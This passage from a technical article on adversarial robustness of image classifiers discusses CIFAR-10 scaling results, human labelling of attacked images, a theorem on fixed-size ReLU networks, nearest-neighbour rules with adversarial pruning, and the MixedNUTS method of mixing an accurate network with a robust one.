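|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (2023) | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
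| RaWideResNet-70-16 (2023) | not given | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | about 366 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first number in each name is the depth and the second is the width factor. WideResNet-82-8 had less than a third of the parameters of WideResNet-70-16 and used about as much computation in training, but it was trained on more images and was more stable. WideResNet-70-16, the larger network of 2023, was therefore not limited by having too few parameters. The best network then combined a larger architecture with 500 million training samples, one in eight of which was a real CIFAR-10 image.

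Synthetic images make it harder to tell a shortage of data from a weakness in training. The generators learned largely from CIFAR-10 itself, so their images add little information to its 50,000 training photographs. Yet the images help a great deal, which suggests that adversarial training on the photographs alone does not use all the information in them. One network trained only on synthetic images had an accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.7%.

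Further growth soon becomes impractical. The best network took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available in 2024, even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data. If the fitted exponents held at that scale, the network would have about 6 trillion parameters and train on about 20 trillion images. No experiment has come close to these values, so the estimate depends heavily on the formula holding so far beyond the data.

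The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, however large the network and the data set become.

### What people see in the altered images

To find out where this ceiling comes from, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network mislabelled under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and the AI model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The three team members then labelled the originals.

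On average, the people labelled 64% of the altered images correctly. If they had also been right about the 7,371 images that the network labelled correctly, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would have been 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the altered images as invalid because they no longer showed their original class clearly enough. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four people who labelled it were correct, or if one was correct with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. One altered image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to the people who labelled it.

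A change of 8/255 can alter what people see in an image, although it is only about a seventh of the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Tramèr and colleagues showed the same effect earlier with handwritten digits.

Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the human estimate rises to 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for about 28% of the network's failures, and in the other 72% the original class is still recognisable.

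People recognised these images without having memorised them, so their results are better evidence than the separation measurements that an accurate and stable classifier is possible for most photographs. But the study had only three human participants, all from its own team. AutoAttack also generated the alterations to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible applies to classifiers that have to judge what an image shows. For them, keeping the original label on an invalid image may be a mistake. A network can still score well on such an image by remembering the original's label. The network that Yang and colleagues trained on the test images had a robust accuracy of 99.99% at practically the same radius as in Bartoldson and colleagues' study, although against a different attack.

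### Results since 2024

According to the June 2026 preprint *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, WideResNet-94-16 still ranked first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 models on the list for this radius, all published between 2018 and 2024. The ranking's record for a single network has stood for about two years, though a better network may exist that nobody has submitted.

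Recent work on adversarial training often uses much smaller networks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) presents a method that changes how strongly units respond, and tests it on an 18-layer residual network and on WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters. The smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a combination of attacks rose by 4.99 points. Accuracy on unaltered images fell slightly, which the paper describes as a common trade-off.

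### Two claims about data and adversarial training

Bastounis and colleagues conclude from their theorem that more data cannot, in general, remove instability, and that adversarial training lowers performance if it raises stability.

In the banded problem, a larger sample contains more alternating points, and a network of fixed size must fail at more of them. On CIFAR-10, however, more data has made networks more stable. In Rice and colleagues' experiment, the 500,000 extra images raised robust accuracy by 6.5 points with the architecture unchanged. In Bartoldson and colleagues' formula, the loss for a fixed network size N also falls steadily as the amount of data D grows, but never below A/N^α + E. More data can therefore remove part of the instability, but the size of the network and the altered images themselves limit how much.

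The first claim still holds in general, since one problem that data cannot fix is enough to prove it. But the theorem does not explain the instability measured on CIFAR-10. It covers only ReLU networks, but the networks of Bartoldson and colleagues use SiLU, a smooth activation function. Even for ReLU networks of this depth, no data set could meet the theorem's condition on the number of examples. The theorem also guarantees too few failures to explain the measurements. A fixed network could have a robust accuracy of 98.5% on the banded problem without contradicting the theorem, while the best network on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 73.7%.

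The second claim predicts that making a network more stable makes it less accurate. Yang and colleagues trained the same architectures with and without attacks, so their results on test images can be compared directly.

| Collection | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 99.20% | 99.31% | 59.83% | 97.21% |
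| MNIST, larger network | 99.51% | 99.48% | 86.01% | 98.03% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 93.47% | 90.33% | 7.89% | 82.25% |
| SVHN | 95.85% | 91.68% | 2.66% | 54.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.81% | 83.51% | 0.00% | 43.51% |

On MNIST, the smaller network became much more stable with no measurable loss of accuracy. Its accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or 11 images out of 10,000 in a single run, which could be chance. Accuracy clearly fell on the other three collections, by amounts ranging from 3 points on Restricted ImageNet to 10 on CIFAR-10.

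The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 has since become smaller, while stability has increased. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%, and WideResNet-94-16 scores far higher on both. Its accuracy of 93.68% is still several points below that of the best ordinary networks, which exceed 99%. These networks have different architectures, so the difference does not measure the effect of adversarial training alone. *VanillaBench* makes this point about comparisons with general accuracy rankings, and also compares robust models with results from the papers that introduced their architectures.

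The drop in accuracy from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also has a different cause from the one in the theorem. A network too small for its problem would have to give up accuracy or stability on the training examples. The adversarially trained network in the table labels 99.84% of its training images correctly, and about 93.5% of them under attack. Most of its loss in accuracy and stability occurs on photographs it has not seen.

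## Classifiers that grow with their data or combine several networks

The image classifiers in the previous section are single networks whose size stays fixed during training. A classifier can instead grow with the data, or combine two networks of fixed size, one accurate and one stable.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule stores every training example with its label and gives a new input the label of the closest stored example. It needs no training, but storing r examples with d coordinates each takes r(d + 1) numbers, so its size grows with the data.

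Its stability at a stored example x depends on D, the distance from x to the nearest stored example of another class. Suppose a perturbation η is shorter than D/2. Then x + η lies less than D/2 from x. By the triangle inequality, its distance to any stored example z of another class is at least

‖x − z‖ − ‖η‖ > D − D/2 = D/2.

The closest stored example to x + η therefore has the same label as x, so the rule's answer does not change. This holds in any norm, if the rule and the attacker use the same one.

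The table shows this applied to the six points on which every network with three hidden units fails, using the ℓ∞ norm and δ = 0.001.

| k | Distance to the nearest point of the other class | Guaranteed radius | Distance to the nearest edge of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.267 | 0.133 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
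| 6 | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

Every radius is far larger than 0.001, the shift in x_2 that is enough to make the small networks fail. The radius at point 6 is slightly too large, because the true label changes 0.011 away but the rule keeps the old label up to 0.014 away. Also storing point 7, at x_1 = 0.133, corrects this by reducing the radius at point 6 to 0.010.

A ReLU network can compute the nearest-neighbour rule. With Euclidean distance, the stored example z closest to x is the one that minimises ‖z‖² − 2z·x, because the remaining term ‖x‖² is the same for every z. Each of these expressions is affine in x. The smaller of two numbers a and b is a − ρ(a − b), so a network can find the smallest of n expressions by comparing them in pairs over about log₂ n layers. This network has a variable architecture, and its weights come directly from the data.

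Storing more examples does not by itself make the nearest-neighbour rule stable on the full problem of Bastounis and colleagues, because the rule always gives x_2 the same importance as x_1. From point 31 on, neighbouring points differ in x_1 by less than 0.001, so a shift of 0.001 in x_2 moves the input closer to the next point, which has the other label. Once the data include these neighbours, the rule fails under this shift at every point from 31 on, and those points have about 19% of the probability. The fixed network of 10,002 units described earlier loses only 1.5%, because it ignores x_2 at the first 5,000 points.

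### New inputs and noisy labels

For an input not in the stored data, let t be the distance to the nearest stored example of the correct class and D the distance to the nearest stored example of any other class. By the same argument, the rule gives the correct label under every perturbation shorter than (D − t)/2. The stored data must therefore cover the region around the new input. If only the first six points are stored, the nearest one to point 7 is point 6, and the rule mislabels point 7 even without a perturbation.

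A common variant takes a majority vote among the k closest examples. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* proves that if k stays fixed and the labels near an input are noisy, the radius of stability at that input shrinks to zero as the data grow. The proof assumes that the inputs have a probability density and that the chance of each label varies continuously with the input.

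For example, if 10% of labels are wrong and k = 3, the probability that three neighbouring examples all have the wrong label is 0.001. As the data grow, even a tiny ball around the input comes to contain many thousands of separate groups of three, so at least one group almost certainly has three wrong labels. A tiny perturbation can then move the input to a point where that group decides the vote. Measuring accuracy does not reveal this instability. With the same noise and k = 1, the radius of stability approaches zero even though accuracy on new noisy labels approaches 82%, compared with a best possible accuracy of 90%.

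Averaging over more neighbours removes the effect of the noise. If k grows at least in proportion to √(d·n·log n) for n examples, but more slowly than n, the rule becomes stable wherever the most accurate classifier is stable. For 60,000 images with 784 pixels, that expression is about 23,000, more than a third of the data, before multiplying by any constant. Such a large k is impractical, and nobody has shown whether it is necessary.

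When the labels are noise-free, a fixed k is enough at any input that lies farther than the required radius from its class boundary, provided the data eventually cover the surrounding region.

### Removing examples to separate the classes

Another approach, from *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, keeps k = 1 and removes the examples that bring the classes close together. It first retains an example if a clear majority of a large group of its neighbours shares its label and the same is true of every example within a distance r. It then retains as many of the others as it can while keeping examples with opposite labels more than r apart.

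The published theorem gives this method a radius of r − 2τ when a new input has a reliable stored example within distance τ. The separation used in the proof justifies only half that radius, r/2 − τ, because the rule's boundary lies halfway between stored examples with opposite labels.

On two small data sets, with two and seven coordinates, the method withstood direct attacks better than the ordinary rule at every radius tested. It also did better than a version of the rule that stores adversarial examples alongside the originals. On handwritten 1s and 7s with all 784 pixels, it was slightly less accurate than the alternatives under small perturbations and more accurate under large ones.

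The method aims at the stable regions of the most accurate classifier, which may itself be unstable. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) therefore aims instead for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at radius r. Its method, adversarial pruning, removes as few training examples as possible so that the remaining examples with different labels are at least 2r apart. An algorithm can treat the examples as points in a graph, connect every pair with different labels that is closer than 2r, and find the smallest set of points whose removal eliminates all the connections. For two classes, it can do this exactly in reasonable time. For three or more, the exact problem is NP-hard, but a simple method removes at most twice as many examples as necessary.

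*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* proved that pruning reaches its target in the limit of infinite data, which Yang and colleagues had not proved. The proof covers both the nearest-neighbour rule and more general rules that weight the stored examples.

For k = 1, Yang and colleagues could measure stability exactly. The nearest-neighbour rule divides the input space into flat-sided cells, one for each stored example. Their attack solves a small optimisation problem for each cell whose label differs from the input's and returns the closest point in any of them. The distance to that point is the true radius of stability, so the attack also serves as a certificate.

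They tested pruning on nine two-class data sets with coordinates scaled between 0 and 1. The table gives five of the results for k = 1 and a separation of 0.3 between the classes. The last column gives the average ℓ∞ distance from 100 correctly labelled test examples to the nearest point where the label changes.

| Data set | Coordinates | Examples kept | Accuracy, before → after | Average distance, before → after |
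|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10 | 473 of 483 | 95.0% → 95.0% | 0.137 → 0.193 |
| Half-moons | 2 | 1,144 of 2,000 | 92.0% → 84.0% | 0.058 → 0.161 |
| Fourclass | 2 | 453 of 662 | 100% → 75.0% | 0.090 → 0.278 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 25 | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0% → 76.5% | 0.029 → 0.075 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 25 | 11,128 of 13,007 | 97.5% → 96.5% | 0.070 → 0.097 |

The average distance rose on all nine data sets. Accuracy fell by 0 to 25 points, though with 200 test examples a difference of a point or two means little. Adversarial training reduced the average distance on eight of the nine data sets. It adds altered copies of the examples to the stored data, and some copies may be close to the other class.

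The choice of separation strongly affects the results. On the half-moons, two interlocking crescents of points, a separation of 0.1 gave an average distance of 0.151 and an accuracy of 91.5%, achieving nearly all of the gain in stability with almost none of the loss in accuracy. On the T-shirts and shirts, a separation of 0.5 left 6,000 examples, all of one class, and accuracy fell to 49.5%.

For the digits, the average distance of 0.097 is less than half the separation, but the half-distance guarantee does not apply directly. The test images are not stored examples, and pruning measured separation in the ℓ∞ norm, while the rule compares Euclidean distances.

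Pruning would not fix the rule on the problem of Bastounis and colleagues either. Far along the sequence, all the points lie close together, so pruning would remove one of the two classes there. The rule would then be stable at the remaining points but would misclassify the removed ones.

### Why raw images are difficult

Yang and colleagues reduced the images of digits and clothes to 25 coordinates before testing, using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. They point out that nearest-neighbour methods normally work on data with few dimensions. This is mainly because the number of examples needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with its dimension. Placing a stored example within 0.1 of every input in the d-dimensional unit cube, in the ℓ∞ norm, takes 5^d examples, which is 25 for two coordinates, 3 × 10^17 for 25 coordinates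 and about 10^548 for the 784 pixels of a digit. Real images fill only a tiny part of the cube, so fewer examples are needed, but how many fewer depends on the images.

Distances also become less informative. Two random points in a cube with 3,072 coordinates, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, typically lie about 22.6 apart in the ℓ2 norm, with a standard deviation of only 0.24. If images were spread like this, the nearest example of the correct class would be almost as far away as the nearest one of a wrong class. The guaranteed radius, (D − t)/2, would then be tiny even where the label was correct.

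For noise-free labels, *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* gives a sufficient number of examples that grows as d⁴. The fourth power comes from a crude inequality in the proof. The number also grows as 1/p², where p is the share of the data that must lie close to each perturbed input. This is a more serious obstacle because the share within a fixed small distance usually shrinks exponentially as the dimension rises.

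### Choosing a network's size from the data

A network that grows might need fewer numbers than the nearest-neighbour rule, because it can compress what it learns instead of storing every example. Bastounis and colleagues prove that the network's size must vary on their problem, but they do not give a procedure for choosing it.

One possible procedure starts with a small network and adds units until the training loss is low enough. The choice of loss matters as much as the ability to add units. With the ordinary loss, the procedure would stop immediately on the banded problem, because the single unit ρ(x_2/δ) already has a loss of zero. With the loss on perturbed examples, the network would need at least four hidden units in one layer to reach zero on the six points, and it would need more as new points arrived.

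On photographs, even the loss on perturbed training examples can be a poor guide to whether a network should be enlarged, because a network can be stable on most of its training images and still fail on new ones. A procedure that used only the training images would then be unlikely to enlarge the network. The loss on images held back from training would be a better guide, although a high loss could also mean that the network needs more data.

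Bartoldson and colleagues' formula for CIFAR-10 is a tested way of matching a network's size to the amount of data. At the best balance, the number of parameters grows as about the 0.92 power of the number of images, so doubling the images calls for about 1.9 times as many parameters. Each network keeps its size during training, but a designer who follows the formula is not using a fixed architecture in the theorem's sense, because the size depends on the number of images. The group's experiments do not isolate the benefit of matching size to data, because the amount and quality of the data also changed.

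### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Combining two existing networks avoids training a new one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, combine an ordinary network g, which is very accurate on unaltered images, with an adversarially trained network h. Each network gives every class i a probability, and the mixture gives it

(1 − α)·g_i(x) + α·h_i(x),

where α lies between 1/2 and 1. The class with the highest total is the answer.

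Whether this works depends on the confidence margin of h, the gap between its highest probability and its second highest. Suppose that h gives the correct class y the highest probability. In the worst case, an attack makes g give probability 1 to some wrong class i. The correct class then has a total of α·h_y, and the wrong class has 1 − α + α·h_i. The correct class still wins if

h_y − h_i > (1 − α)/α.

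If h is correct with a margin above this threshold under every allowed perturbation, the mixture is stable too, whatever g outputs. A smaller α gives g more influence but requires a larger margin. If α is below 1/2, the threshold exceeds 1, which no margin can reach.

The table shows three images of a cat with α = 0.6, which puts the threshold at about 0.67.

| Image | h: cat, dog | Answer of g | Mixture: cat, dog |
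|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.40, 0.50 | cat | 0.64, 0.30 |
| Attacked | 0.85, 0.05 | dog | 0.51, 0.43 |
| Attacked | 0.60, 0.30 | dog | 0.36, 0.58 |

In the first row, g corrects a mistake that h makes with little confidence. In the second, h is confident enough to override g. In the third, h is right, but its margin of 0.30 is too small to override g. A good mixture therefore needs a robust network that is confident when it is right, even under attack, and less confident when it is wrong. Bai and colleagues found this pattern in many adversarially trained networks. Ordinary networks show the opposite and often give wrong answers under attack with a margin close to 1.

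MixedNUTS strengthens the pattern without retraining either network. It sets g's probability to 1 for the class g predicts and 0 for the rest, so g is no more confident under attack than on a clean image. It then rescales h's scores, pushes low scores toward zero and raises the results to a power. This widens large margins and narrows small ones, and almost never changes the class h predicts.

Three numbers control the transformation. A search over 512 combinations of their values finds the one that lets g correct the most mistakes on unaltered images, while h keeps a large enough margin on a chosen share of the attacked images that it labels correctly. The search first requires an attack on 1,000 images, which takes about one hour for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and three hours for ImageNet. The search itself then takes less than ten seconds on a laptop.

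The next table includes adaptive smoothing, an earlier kind of mixture that needs additional training.

| Collection | Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| CIFAR-100 | Best single robust network at the time | 75.22% | 42.67% |
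| ImageNet | MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS was 7.86 points more accurate than the best single robust network, but its robust accuracy was 0.87 points lower. The benefit is smaller on CIFAR-10, where single robust networks were already more than 93% accurate. On that dataset, WideResNet-94-16, also from 2024, is 1.5 points less accurate than MixedNUTS but 4 points more robust. Mixing thus recovers much of the accuracy lost in adversarial training, but it does not make the robust network more stable.

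A mixture has more parameters than either of its networks, and that alone might explain the gain. To check, Bai and colleagues used TRADES to train a larger single network with the same parameter count and computation as the mixture. It did no better than the smaller TRADES network. They suspect the training schedule did not suit the larger size, so a well-tuned single network might still match the mixture.

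### Attacking the whole mixture

A fair test has to attack the combined system, because a perturbation that fools one network may not fool the mixture. MixedNUTS makes this harder because g now outputs only zeros and ones, so a small change to the image usually leaves its output unchanged. An attack that follows the slope of the loss gets no information from g and may fail for that reason alone, which would make the mixture look more stable than it is.

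Bai and colleagues therefore gave the attacker full access to both networks and built a substitute mixture in which the output of g varies smoothly. They attacked the substitute and tried the resulting perturbations on the real mixture. They designed two strengthened versions of AutoAttack for these tests.

The margin inequality could provide a guarantee, which no attack can. This would require proving that h keeps a margin above (1 − α)/α everywhere within the radius, which is a stronger condition than h keeping its label.

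### Mixtures and the fixed-architecture theorem

Combining two networks of fixed size by a fixed formula produces another classifier of fixed size. If both are ReLU networks and the formula averages their scores, the two networks side by side form one wider ReLU network, so the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues applies to the combination.

For example, averaging two networks with three hidden units each gives a network with six hidden units and at most seven linear pieces, which can label up to eight alternating points correctly. It therefore takes nine alternating points, instead of six, to rule out a stable classifier.

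The theorem does not cover MixedNUTS, because its conversion of scores to probabilities and its transformation of h are not piecewise linear. Some mixtures of this kind are still subject to the underlying limit. Suppose there are two labels, g and h are ReLU networks, and the mixture replaces the output of g by zeros and ones but leaves the probabilities of h unchanged. Along a line, the label g gives can change only a limited number of times. Between those changes, the mixture compares the probability from h with a fixed threshold. That probability rises or falls with the score of h, so it crosses the threshold at most once on each linear piece. The sizes of the two networks therefore limit how often the mixture can change its label, and it fails on a long enough alternating sequence.
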